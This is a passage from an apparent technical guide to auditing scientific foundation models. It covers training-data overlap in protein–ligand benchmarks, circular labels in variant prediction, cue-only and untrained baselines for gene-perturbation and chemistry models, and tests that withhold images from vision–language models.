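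DUD-E fails the same test more clearly. Cheng and Zhang report that a nearest-neighbour lookup reached an AUROC of 0.991 on it, while the neural networks in their comparison scored between 0.818 and 0.850. They recommend moving to better-balanced benchmarks such as LIT-PCBA.

### Retraining without the overlap: PDBbind and CASF

A stronger check is to remove the overlap and train again. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues did this in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025) for models that predict how strongly a small molecule (the ligand) binds to a protein. Developers usually train these models on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 protein–ligand complexes with known structures and binding strengths, and test them on the CASF benchmark. Graber and colleagues compared every training complex with every test complex and found nearly 600 very similar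 pairs, which involved 49% of the test complexes.

Their cleaned training set, CleanSplit, leaves out a training complex if it matches any test complex on all three of these criteria:

- The proteins have similar folds (a TM score above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical).
- *T* + (1 − *d*) is above 0.8, where *T* is the Tanimoto similarity of the ligands and *d* is the distance between their positions once the proteins are aligned.
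- The binding strengths differ by no more than 1 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten.

It also leaves out any complex with a nearly identical ligand (*T* above 0.9) and a similar binding strength. These rules removed 711 complexes. The team then removed another 1,451 to thin out clusters of near duplicates within the training set.

The researchers also wrote two lookups. One averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes, and the other uses the five training complexes with the most similar ligands. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on CASF-2016, on the same logarithmic scale. Pafnucy is a neural network from 2018, and GEMS is the team's own model.

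| Method | Error with all of PDBbind | Error with CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Five most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30, and most of its advantage over the lookups disappeared. GenScore, a more recent model, lost much less and ended at 1.362. The team could not retrain most of the other leading models, often because the developers had not released the training code or data.

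Any model might do worse with less training data, so the drop in performance needs a control. Graber and colleagues had 144 test complexes as a control, none of which ever had a close match in PDBbind. Removing the duplicates from the training data lowered GEMS's error on these complexes from 1.483 to 1.367, even though the resulting training set, CleanSplit, is about 12% smaller.

The filter may exaggerate the other drops because it removes a similar training complex only if its binding strength is also similar. This rule is meant to keep instructive cases where a small chemical change has a large effect, but it leaves only close matches whose binding strength differs from that of the test complex. These matches mislead a model that relies on them, so the test is harsher than testing it on complexes unlike any in its training data.

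*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reorganised the same database without this feature, by limiting the similarity of both proteins and ligands between training and test. *HonestAffinity* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this split to examine two common additions to a binding model. The first replaces a simple code for each amino acid with the embedding from ESM-2, a large protein language model. The second marks the amino acids that line the binding pocket. The table shows how much each addition changed the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength.

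| Addition | CASF-2016 | Strictest leak-proof test |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 embedding | +0.034 | −0.064 |
| Pocket marker | +0.063 | −0.023 |

Both additions improve results on the familiar benchmark but worsen them on unfamiliar proteins, so anyone who saw only the CASF column would have kept both. Wei and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 mainly helps to distinguish members of protein families already familiar to the model. They recommend reporting every such comparison on both the usual test and a leak-proof one. The results vary considerably between training runs, but ESM-2 still worsened performance on the strictest test when the team resampled the test complexes. Protein language models don't always have this effect. GEMS also uses ESM-2, and Graber and colleagues found that language model embeddings improved its results on CleanSplit.

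### Accuracy as a function of similarity: Runs N' Poses

Splitting data into training and test sets treats similarity as yes or no, although it is a matter of degree. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. The study tested co-folding models, the best known of which is AlphaFold 3. These models predict the shape of a protein together with the position and shape of a ligand in its binding pocket. The benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off of the four models compared.

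The similarity score is the product of how much of the test system's pocket a training system covers and how well the two ligands overlap in volume and chemical features. A training system counts as similar only if its ligand has a similar pose in a similar pocket. A prediction counts as a success if it places the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position and gets the contacts between ligand and protein largely right.

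For all four models, success fell steadily as similarity to the training data fell. A random or date-based test set would have hidden this, because about 75% of the ligands in the benchmark score above 50 for similarity even though every system is newer than the training data. In PoseBusters, the test set with the eight near copies, the figure is 87%. The thresholds that developers use to screen out overlap also miss many cases, because two proteins can be less than 40% identical in sequence and still hold similar ligands in the same pose.

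To check whether low-similarity systems are simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues put each ligand back into its true protein structure with conventional physics-based software, which was not trained on known poses. The software did about equally well at every level of similarity. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training system. At high similarity, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when judged by the ligand's position alone. They conclude that the models largely memorise poses.

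The pattern also held for Boltz-2. Its training data run to June 2023 and include more systems like those in the test, but it was not noticeably better than its predecessor at a given level of similarity. For the low-similarity test systems, the training data usually contain a similar protein but not a similar pose. Even in the 30 to 40 similarity band, the test protein shares on average more than 60% of its sequence with the nearest training system. The successes at low similarity were mainly with ligands such as cofactors, small helper molecules that appear in many different pockets in the training data.

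*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that on the 90 ligands in the lowest band, from 0 to 20, AlphaFold 3 succeeded for 28.9%, ESMFold2 for 27.8%, Protenix for 21.1% and OpenDDE for 15.6%. AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 differ by a single ligand, and the 95% interval for AlphaFold 3 is roughly 20% to 38%. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) reports overall success rates of 74.4% for AlphaFold 3 and 85.2% for its own model on the more recent part of the same benchmark. It counts the best of five predictions and uses a different criterion for success, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable, but these differences do not account for the 45-point gap between the two AlphaFold 3 figures.

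How much the low end matters depends on the use. According to the commentary on co-folding, developers hold that most drug discovery concerns familiar proteins, while other researchers think most of it is aimed at new ones. A model can also be useful for new ligands in a well-studied pocket. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold 3 put 94% of the ligands in the right part of the binding site of Mac1, a viral protein, compared with 83% for a conventional program. Placing a ligand in the right part of the site is a looser criterion than the one in Runs N' Poses.

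### Two circularities in predicting harmful variants

Models that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease learn from public databases where laboratories have labelled variants as harmful or harmless. In a 2015 paper in *Human Mutation*, Dominik Grimm and colleagues described two ways tests of these models become circular.

One form of leakage occurs when the same variants appear in both the training and test sets. Variant databases contain entries copied from one another, so a test set from one database may largely repeat a training set from another. Removing exact duplicates is hard because a variant has different names depending on the reference sequence, and different DNA changes can produce the same protein change. An auditor has to convert all variants to one notation and also remove those that match at the protein level.

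The other kind of circularity can occur even when no variant is in both the training and test sets. In many genes, nearly all known variants carry the same label, often because researchers studied the gene only in patients or only in healthy people. A model can then learn which genes are "harmful" and ignore the variant. Suppose a test set has 1,000 variants, with 450 in genes where every known variant is harmful, 450 in genes where every known variant is harmless, and 100 in genes with an even mix. A predictor that uses only how often each gene's training variants were harmful gets all of the first 900 right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.995. On the 100 variants in mixed genes, its AUROC is only 0.50.

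Doctors most need help with those mixed genes, so the score within them is the one to report. Holding out whole genes also removes the memorised labels, though a model may still recognise related genes. Neither step helps if a laboratory used a prediction program's output when it assigned the label, which clinical guidelines allow as one piece of evidence. In that case, the auditor should prefer labels from laboratory experiments on the variants.

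### Species that the databases over-represent

Protein language models learn without labels, by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of natural sequences. Researchers then use the probability a model assigns to a sequence to estimate how well the protein would work. This assumes that a protein is more likely to work well if its sequence resembles many others in the training data. But a sequence can also have many close matches because biologists have sequenced many close relatives of the species it comes from.

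A database might contain 100 sequences of a protein, 90 from a well-studied group of species and 10 from a neglected group. At one position, the 90 have the amino acid leucine and the 10 have valine, which works just as well there. A model that has learned only these frequencies would score a change from valine to leucine at ln(0.9 / 0.1) = +2.2, an apparent improvement. If the two groups were sampled equally, the score would be zero. Real models also use the rest of the sequence, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

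In a 2024 paper on unequal sampling across the tree of life, Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt showed that models score sequences from some species systematically higher, whatever the protein, largely because the databases contain more sequences from those species and their relatives. This bias can harm protein design. An engineer who starts with a protein from a heat-loving microbe and follows the model's scores may make it more like the versions found in ordinary species, and lose the heat resistance.

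To check for this, an auditor can take many proteins that occur in a wide range of species and rank the species by score for each protein. If the same species rank highest every time, the score partly reflects how often each species appears in the database. Comparing variants only within one species avoids the crudest form of this error, but a change towards the version over-represented in the database still gets an inflated score.

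### A short procedure

For any model whose training data are available, the check has five steps:

1. Choose a similarity measure that covers everything the answer depends on. For binding, that means the protein, the ligand and the pose.
2. For each test item, find the most similar item in the training data, including the pretraining data.
3. Divide the test items into bands of similarity and plot the model's score in each band, with error bars. Plot a nearest-neighbour lookup on the same axes.
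4. Check whether the low bands are harder in themselves, for instance with a method that does not learn from the training set.
5. Report the score in the lowest band, and the number of items in it, next to the overall score.

The last step matters because the lowest band has little effect on the overall score. In the version of Runs N' Poses on the benchmarking site Polaris (Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*), that band has 76 of the 2,073 systems. A model that doubled its success in that band from 25% to 50% would raise its overall score by less than one percentage point.

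A falling curve shows that performance depends on similar training items. It does not prove copying, because having more similar examples also gives a model more to learn from. If the lookup's curve matches the model's, the model adds little to a search of its training data.

A chemist with a new molecule cannot always use the curve, because the similarity score in Runs N' Poses requires the true pose, which is what the chemist wants to predict. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, propose running the model 25 times and measuring how closely the poses agree. Their agreement score separated correct from incorrect predictions with a mean AUROC of 0.866 across seven models, against 0.757 for a standard confidence score. It also did better than similarity to the training set. The score indicates whether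 a pose is likely to be right, but not whether the model memorised it, because a memorised pose would also come out the same way every time.

### When the training data are undisclosed

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that its drug design system, IsoDDE, had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the lowest similarity band of Runs N' Poses (0 to 20), which holds systems unlike the public structures released by September 2021. Clinical Laboratory International gives the figures as 50% against 23.3%. If the result reflects generalisation, it is a large advance on the problem that Škrinjar and colleagues described. But the system is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that outside scientists can only guess how to match it. If IsoDDE trained on later or private structures, some systems in the band might resemble its training data, and outsiders cannot recompute the similarities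 to check. Dobles and colleagues, whose model also belongs to a company, do state that they used the same cut-off date and no proprietary experimental data.

An auditor who doesn't have the training data can treat everything public before the model's release as training data, and measure how similar each test item is to it. A good score on items unlike any of that data is some evidence that the model didn't learn the answers in training, though it may have seen them in private data. Test items that nobody outside the auditor's institution has seen, such as unpublished crystal structures or recent patient records, are better still. The auditor should keep them off any service that may retain inputs for later training, because they can't be reused to test a model that may have trained on them.

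For models that answer in words, the auditor can enter the first half of a benchmark question and see whether the model completes it word for word. If it does, the question was almost certainly in the training data. Failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the question was absent, because a model can retain an answer without being able to reproduce the question. Comparing scores on published questions with scores on new ones of matched difficulty is more informative. For co-folding models, the auditor can test for a memorized pose by altering the binding site so that the ligand should no longer fit, as a later section describes.

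If there are no unseen test items, the auditor should record the overlap as undecidable. The benchmark score then measures performance on cases the model may have seen in training. A buyer who needs the model for new proteins or new patients should ask the developer for the training cut-off date and a similarity curve before relying on it.

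## Comparing the model with simple and deliberately uninformed ones

The lookup programs in the previous section are baselines, meaning simple or deliberately restricted models whose scores show how well a model can do without the ability a developer claims. An audit can use three kinds of baseline, each testing a different claim.

| Baseline | What it receives | What a tie with the foundation model means |
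|---|---|---|
| Simple model | The same input, processed by a linear model, a random forest or a lookup | The task, as scored, does not require the larger model |
| Cue-only model | Only the suspect cue | The score is no evidence that the larger model uses anything else |
| Untrained network | The same input and architecture, with random weights | Pretraining added nothing for this task |

The comparison with a cue-only model is the most relevant to whether a model is right for the right reasons. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate and predicting mutations from tumour grade were both comparisons of this kind, as are the text-only models of X-ray questions in the next section. Comparisons with simple models and untrained networks test the developer's explanation for a good score, usually that the model learned some biology in pretraining. They don't show which evidence the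 model uses, because a simple model can rely on the same shortcut as a large one.

### Predicting a drug's activity from its author

A chemistry laboratory may work on the same few proteins for decades and build most of its molecules from the same parts. If a model can recognise the laboratory from a molecule, it can guess which proteins the molecule was meant to bind. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) tested how accurate such guesses are, using molecules from the ChEMBL database and the author lists of the papers that reported them. The study was limited to 1,815 authors, each with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules.

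In stage one, they trained a classifier to predict a molecule's author from its fingerprint of chemical fragments. They split the data by scaffold and counted a prediction as correct if the predicted author was anywhere on the paper's author list. The classifier's first choice was correct for 27% of the test molecules, and its top five included a correct author for 60%. Guessing from how often each author appears gives a top-five accuracy of 0.15%. Some authors are especially easy to recognise. The classifier ranked Carrie Haskell-Luevano first for 75.5% of her held-out molecules, many of which are large rings built from unusual amino acids.

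In stage two, a second model received the classifier's 1,815 author probabilities for a molecule and an identifier for a protein, but no direct description of the molecule. It predicted whether the molecule is active against the protein, which means having a measurable effect at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less. About a quarter of the pairs are active. Blevins and Quigley compared this model with models of the same type given different inputs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random scaffold splits. Average precision measures how well a model places active pairs at the top of its ranking.

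| Input | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 0.500 | 0.249 ± 0.036 |
| Protein and molecular weight | 0.517 ± 0.043 | 0.288 ± 0.079 |
| Protein and author probabilities | 0.652 ± 0.064 | 0.399 ± 0.107 |
| Protein and fingerprint | 0.656 ± 0.067 | 0.430 ± 0.107 |
| Protein, fingerprint and author probabilities | 0.658 ± 0.065 | 0.415 ± 0.111 |

Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can do well on such data by learning which laboratories work on which targets and with which kinds of molecules.

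However, the author probabilities are calculated from the molecule's structure. The classifier gives an author a high probability because the molecule contains that author's usual fragments, so the 1,815 probabilities also describe the molecule, in terms of whose work it resembles. To measure how much structural information the probabilities retain, Blevins and Quigley chose fragments at random from a 512-position fingerprint and trained a simple probe for each one to predict from the probabilities whether the molecule contains it. The median AUROC was about 0.9. The stage-two model therefore had indirect access to much of the structure and could have learned ordinary chemistry from it. For example, if one laboratory makes nearly all the molecules with a certain ring, and that ring binds a certain protein, then whether a molecule resembles that laboratory's work is almost the same variable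 as whether it contains the ring.

The near-tie shows that, on this benchmark, reducing a molecule to its resemblance to 1,815 authors loses almost nothing that this fingerprint model could use, at least as measured by AUROC. A score of 0.656 is therefore no evidence that a model uses any chemistry beyond what distinguishes laboratories. The near-tie does not prove that the fingerprint model works by recognising authors. It is also little help in judging larger models, because 0.656 is a low score. A foundation model that reached 0.80 on the same splits would have to be using something that the author-based model could not.

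Several tests could separate the two explanations:

- Give the stage-two model the real author names in place of the predicted probabilities. The names contain no structural detail beyond what is typical of the author.
- Hold out all the molecules of some authors. Blevins and Quigley recommend such author-disjoint splits but did not run them. New authors also bring new chemistry, so the drop needs comparing with the drop from holding out equally unfamiliar molecules by known authors.
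- Score the fingerprint model on one author's molecules against one protein, where the author cannot help.

Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, ran the two-stage test on five materials science tasks and also used the journal and year of publication as cues. For one task, predicting the colour of light that a molecule emits, Jablonka also tried the real bibliographic data. The real data worked about as well as the predicted data, better than always guessing the average but worse than chemical descriptors. The result with real data is cleaner evidence that provenance predicts the property. For battery capacity, the bibliographic model did no better than guessing the average, so the problem does not arise in every dataset.

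In Jablonka's study, the bibliographic and chemical models came closest to a tie when picking out the most efficient 10% of solar cell materials, with accuracies of 0.900 and 0.899. Accuracy is misleading here because a model that answers "no" every time is right for about 90% of the materials, so neither result shows any ability. The study's own uninformed baseline guessed "yes" for a random 10%, which gives an accuracy of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and makes both models look good by comparison. Jablonka does warn that the size of the effect depends on the metric.

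### The mean response to a gene change

Models that predict how cells respond to a gene change have a less obvious cue. In the experiments these models learn from, researchers switch a gene off or turn it up in many cells, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Nobody can test every gene and combination of genes in every cell type, so developers train models to predict the results of experiments not yet done. The well-known scGPT and scFoundation are foundation models pretrained on millions of cells. GEARS is a smaller neural network that uses databases of gene function.

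The mean-response baseline averages all the altered cells in the training set and predicts that average for every new gene. It doesn't use any information about which gene the researchers changed, so it is in effect a cue-only model, where the cue is that they changed some gene.

A common metric, Pearson delta, rewards this baseline. It subtracts the average of untreated cells from both the predicted and the measured activity, and then correlates the two sets of differences across genes. Suppose that any gene change causes a general stress response, and that changing gene A also has effects of its own:

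| Change from untreated cells | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stress response | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Effect specific to gene A | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Measured total for gene A | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 |

The mean-response baseline predicts the first row, which correlates at 0.89 with the measured total. A model that predicts the specific effect perfectly but omits the stress response predicts the second row and scores only 0.45. Measuring change from the average altered cell instead of the untreated one removes the stress response from the measured total, leaving only the specific effect. The baseline then predicts no change and gets no credit, while a model that predicts both the stress response and the specific effect scores 1.

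Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, showed that this happens in real data. Across ten datasets, the mean-response baseline had a higher Pearson delta than scGPT, GEARS or a third model, CPA, for genes not changed in training. The researchers measured the shared response in each dataset as the average cosine similarity between the effect of each gene change and the average effect, where 1 means that all changes push the cell in the same direction. It was 0.76 in the Adamson dataset, which targeted genes involved in one cellular process, and 0.32 in the much broader Replogle screen of K562 leukaemia cells. The models scored better on datasets with a larger shared response, with a correlation of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

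Some of the shared response is real biology. In another Replogle dataset, 46% of altered cells were in G1, the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells. This is probably because many gene changes damage the chromosomes and the cells then stop dividing. Predicting this shift is legitimate for a model meant to describe altered cells in general, but it is a shortcut if the model is supposed to show what one particular gene does.

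When Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes relative to the average altered cell, every method scored low on new genes, but scGPT scored marginally higher than the others. Its predictions also separated gene changes that cause high chromosomal instability from those that cause little, with an AUROC of 0.73, while no other method did substantially better than chance. Fine-tuned scGPT therefore seems to have learned something specific about genes that the usual metric did not show.

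### Simple models of single and double changes

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. Its main metric was the distance between predicted and measured activity across the 1,000 most active genes, so a flawed correlation cannot explain its results.

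Part of the study used cells in which researchers had increased the activity of two genes at once. The models trained on 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, and were tested on another 62 pairs. The additive baseline used only the single-gene changes. If a gene's expression on a logarithmic scale is 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 after changing gene A and 5.5 after changing gene B, the baseline predicts 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5 after changing both. Over five random splits, all the models had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

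The additive baseline cannot, by design, predict interactions, where changing two genes together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Predicting interactions is the main reason to want a more complex model. The full dataset contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. No model was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts the untreated state. One reason is that for most measured genes, scGPT and two of the other foundation models made the same prediction whichever genes the researchers had changed.

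No deep learning model consistently beat the mean response or a simple linear model at predicting the effect of changing a single gene that had not been changed in training. The linear model represents each measured gene and each changed gene by ten numbers, and fits a small table of weights to connect them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then replaced the ten numbers for each measured gene with embeddings from scGPT or scFoundation. This version beat the mean response, but did not consistently beat the linear model without pretraining. A version that took its numbers for the changed genes from similar experiments in another cell line did so consistently, which suggests that data on altered cells helped more than the data on millions of unaltered cells used to pretrain scGPT and scFoundation.

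The baselines in developers' own papers can be too weak to reveal this. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that the linear model in scGPT's original benchmark appears to predict no change for any gene missing from the training data. They also asked the developers of the models they tested to review the study's code, because a badly run model can also do worse than a baseline. Their study covers four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

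### Whether the metric decides the winner

Some researchers reply that these comparisons mostly reveal faults in the metrics. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so an unweighted error mainly reflects thousands of genes for which the average is a good prediction. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the genes that do respond. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests 13 metrics on 14 datasets, checking whether each metric scores a positive control well above negative controls such as the mean response. Mean squared error and Pearson delta often failed this test. Weighted and rank-based metrics passed more consistently, and on those metrics deep learning models beat the mean, untreated and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one.

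The argument is strong because it uses controls to evaluate each metric, regardless of which model wins. Without such controls, anyone who tries 13 metrics could find one that favours the model they prefer. But the result concerns uninformative baselines, and beating those is a modest achievement.

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this reply, but its results do not settle the matter in favour of deep learning. It compared nine models, three of them baselines, on new cell lines, donors, gene changes and drugs, and on data from other studies. For the donors least like those in training, all nine models' predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with the measured response, but only about 35% of the 50 genes predicted to change most were among the 50 that did. For pairs of genes that had both appeared in training, this overlap was below 20% for every model. On new drugs, two of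 the better models got the direction of change right for about 81% of the affected genes but predicted changes less than 30% as large as the real ones.

PRNet, a deep learning model, was best at identifying affected genes in new cancer cell lines. A linear baseline had the best overall rank for new donors, and no model ranked first in all four groups of tasks. These results are weaker evidence about foundation models, because Mao and colleagues used scGPT and related models only to choose dissimilar test cases and did not include them among the nine methods compared. One of the successful baselines is a simple neural network, so its good results are not evidence against neural networks in general.

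Gene-specific metrics can also be flawed. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in how benchmarks decide which genes a model predicts will change. Many models predict a single profile for each gene perturbation, but the evaluation software expects one for every cell. Developers therefore copy the profile, and a statistical test then treats the copies as independent cells.

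Suppose a model's predicted value for one gene is higher than the values in 65 of 100 untreated cells. Testing that prediction once, with the software's normal approximation, gives *p* ≈ 0.6, which is unremarkable. Copying the prediction 100 times multiplies the test statistic by 7.62, which lowers *p* to about 0.0001 without adding any information. Of 620.9 million combinations of gene change and measured gene, 67.1% counted as significant. For a baseline that predicts the average untreated cell, the share was 69.2%. The baseline's share is probably this high because gene readings are skewed, so their average is above the reading in most individual cells.

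The fault mainly distorts precision, the share of a model's predicted genes that really are among the most affected. When the researchers extended the list from 50 genes to 4,000, the best method by precision changed in 86.7% of their comparisons. For other metrics it changed in at most a third. They therefore based their final ranking on short lists of 50 to 200 genes, averaged over six datasets:

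| Method | Mean squared error | Pearson delta | Overlap with the most affected genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, gene function database | 0.127 | 0.548 | 7.2% |
| Random forest, scFoundation embeddings | 0.118 | 0.519 | 7.1% |
| Mean response | 0.124 | 0.489 | 6.7% |
| Linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 0.143 | 0.477 | 6.1% |
| Linear head, scFoundation embeddings | 0.123 | 0.460 | 6.4% |
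| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.452 | 6.3% |
| Average untreated cell | 0.146 | 0.332 | 4.7% |

The scFoundation embeddings beat the mean response on all three metrics with a random forest as the task head, but on only one with a linear head. A model may therefore lose to a baseline because of its task head, so an auditor should try more than one head before attributing the loss to the encoder. The best overlap is only half a percentage point above that of the mean response. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the dispute over foundation models unresolved and advises choosing metrics to suit the intended use. For a biologist who wants a list of genes to follow up, the relevant metric is overlap, and all of these methods do poorly on it.

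### Untrained weights and the value of pretraining

An untrained network is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because random weights still turn similar inputs into similar embeddings, which a task head can use much as it would use the raw data. A larger embedding also gives the head more features, some of which will fit the labels by luck. A fair comparison therefore uses an untrained network of the same size as the pretrained one, with several random initialisations. If the developer fine-tunes the whole pretrained network, the untrained one needs the same fine-tuning.

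In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested two foundation models, Geneformer and scGPT, without fine-tuning. They checked whether cells of the same type clustered together in the models' embeddings of five datasets. Keeping only the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells worked better overall than either model. They also compared an untrained scGPT, which has random weights, with versions pretrained on 814,000 kidney cells, 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, and 33 million cells from many tissues. Each pretrained version had a higher median score than the untrained one, and the improvement was clear on one set of blood cells. On some other datasets, the kidney version was no better than the untrained one. The version trained on 33 million cells did slightly worse than the blood and bone marrow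 version, even on other tissues.

*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of foundation models in single-cell biology*, a summary for Microsoft by Rosenfield, Lu and colleagues, reports that the foundation models were in some cases worse than untrained versions. Median performance was better with pretraining, but the benefit depends on the dataset, so a developer who claims it for a particular task should demonstrate it on that task. scGPT also did poorly at the task it was pretrained on, filling in hidden gene readings. Without its cell embedding it was less accurate than predicting the mean, and with the embedding it was only slightly better.

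*Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on recognising cell types, telling infected cells from healthy ones, and transferring cell labels from one species to another. The simple pipelines converted each cell's gene readings to ranks and classified the cells with linear methods. For recognising human cell types, they kept 22,000 genes and compressed them to 220 numbers per cell. Souza and Mehta also reran the foundation models, including the recent TranscriptFormer, on identical splits. The simple pipelines matched or came close to the best results on several benchmarks and beat the foundation models on cell types and species absent from the training data. For human cell types, the splits divided cells at random within each type, not by donor, which may inflate all the scores but gives both kinds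 of model the same opportunity to benefit.

Pretraining can matter more when labels are scarce. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* reports that, without labels, single-cell foundation models rarely beat a standard pipeline, but with only one labelled cell per type, many beat raw gene readings. A baseline comparison should therefore use about as many labelled examples as the eventual user will have.

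### Reading the margin

Subtracting the cue-only score from the model's score does not show how much of the model's performance comes from biology, because AUROCs are not additive. Suppose that a hospital cue and signs of disease in the lungs are independent, and that each alone gives an AUROC of 0.70. By a standard formula, a model that combines them optimally scores about 0.77. This is only 0.07 above the cue-only model, although the lung signs alone score 0.20 above chance. The same margin could also arise without any biology, if the model detects the cue in finer detail than the baseline does, for instance the department as well as the hospital.

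How much a margin means also depends on the best score achievable. In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, Palla describes a positive control for gene-change experiments that gives an upper bound by resampling real cells with the same change as the test cells. If the mean response scores 0.20 and the model 0.26, the model has covered 60% of the distance to an upper bound of 0.30, but only 9% of the distance to one of 0.90. An upper bound can be low because of the data. In *Score Distributions, Not Cells*, Marrakchi, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which of 380 conditions a real cell had undergone. The classifiers identified a single cell's condition correctly only 19% to 31% of the time, because the conditions overlap. Averaging their outputs over all the cells in a condition raised accuracy to between 98% and 100%.

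An upper bound can also show where a model falls short. *The Delta Gap* (2026) tested a method that predicts a gene's effect from the most similar gene changes in the training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.211 with the measured effects. When the true answers were used to choose the most similar changes, the correlation was 0.592. The training data therefore contained useful examples that the method had failed to find.

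Finally, the margin needs an error bar of its own. Some splits are harder than others for every model, so the spread of each model's scores says little about the difference between them. In this invented example, the two averages look indistinguishable, but the model wins on every split:

| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Split 5 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
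| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 ± 0.06 |
| Model | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |

Even the differences are not fully independent, because random splits of one dataset reuse most of the same examples. Resampling the test items gives another estimate of the uncertainty, as long as the auditor resamples whole patients or whole gene changes rather than single images or cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did this for the ratio of each model's error to the error of the mean response.

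Blevins and Quigley give a standard deviation for each model but not for the differences between models. Their AUROC gap of 0.004 could be a small, consistent lead for the fingerprint or the average of large swings in both directions. The same is true of the 0.031 gap in average precision. To call a result a tie, an auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 0.01, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.01 and +0.01. An interval from −0.03 to +0.04 would be too wide to show either a tie or a difference that matters.

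## Withholding the image from medical question-answering models

A vision–language model takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. Its cue-only baseline is the question without the image. An auditor asks every question in a benchmark twice, with and without the image, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two accuracies.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the word "mirage" for an answer that describes an image nobody supplied and shows no doubt about it. They summarise the test in a mirage score:

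mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

MicroVQA is a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them correctly without the images (43.8%) and scored 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5 = 71%. Google's Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 correctly without the images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, so its mirage score is 47%.

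The mirage score should be reported alongside the score that guessing would produce. MicroVQA questions have five options, so a model that always used the image when it had one, and guessed at random when it didn't, would still get 20% right without images. If it got 61.5% right with images, its mirage score would be 33%. On yes/no questions, a model that was 80% accurate with images would have a mirage score of 63% from guessing alone.

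### Four frontier models on six benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without images on three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA, and the exam-style MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The prompts were identical in both conditions, so they referred to an image even when there was none. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Part of the retained accuracy is due to chance, since the VQA-RAD questions were all yes/no and guessing would get about half of them right.

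The paper also states that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. Its question counts show exceptions for Gemini-3-Pro, which gained 36.7 points from images on MicroVQA after scoring 32.1% without them, and 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM after scoring 37.9%.

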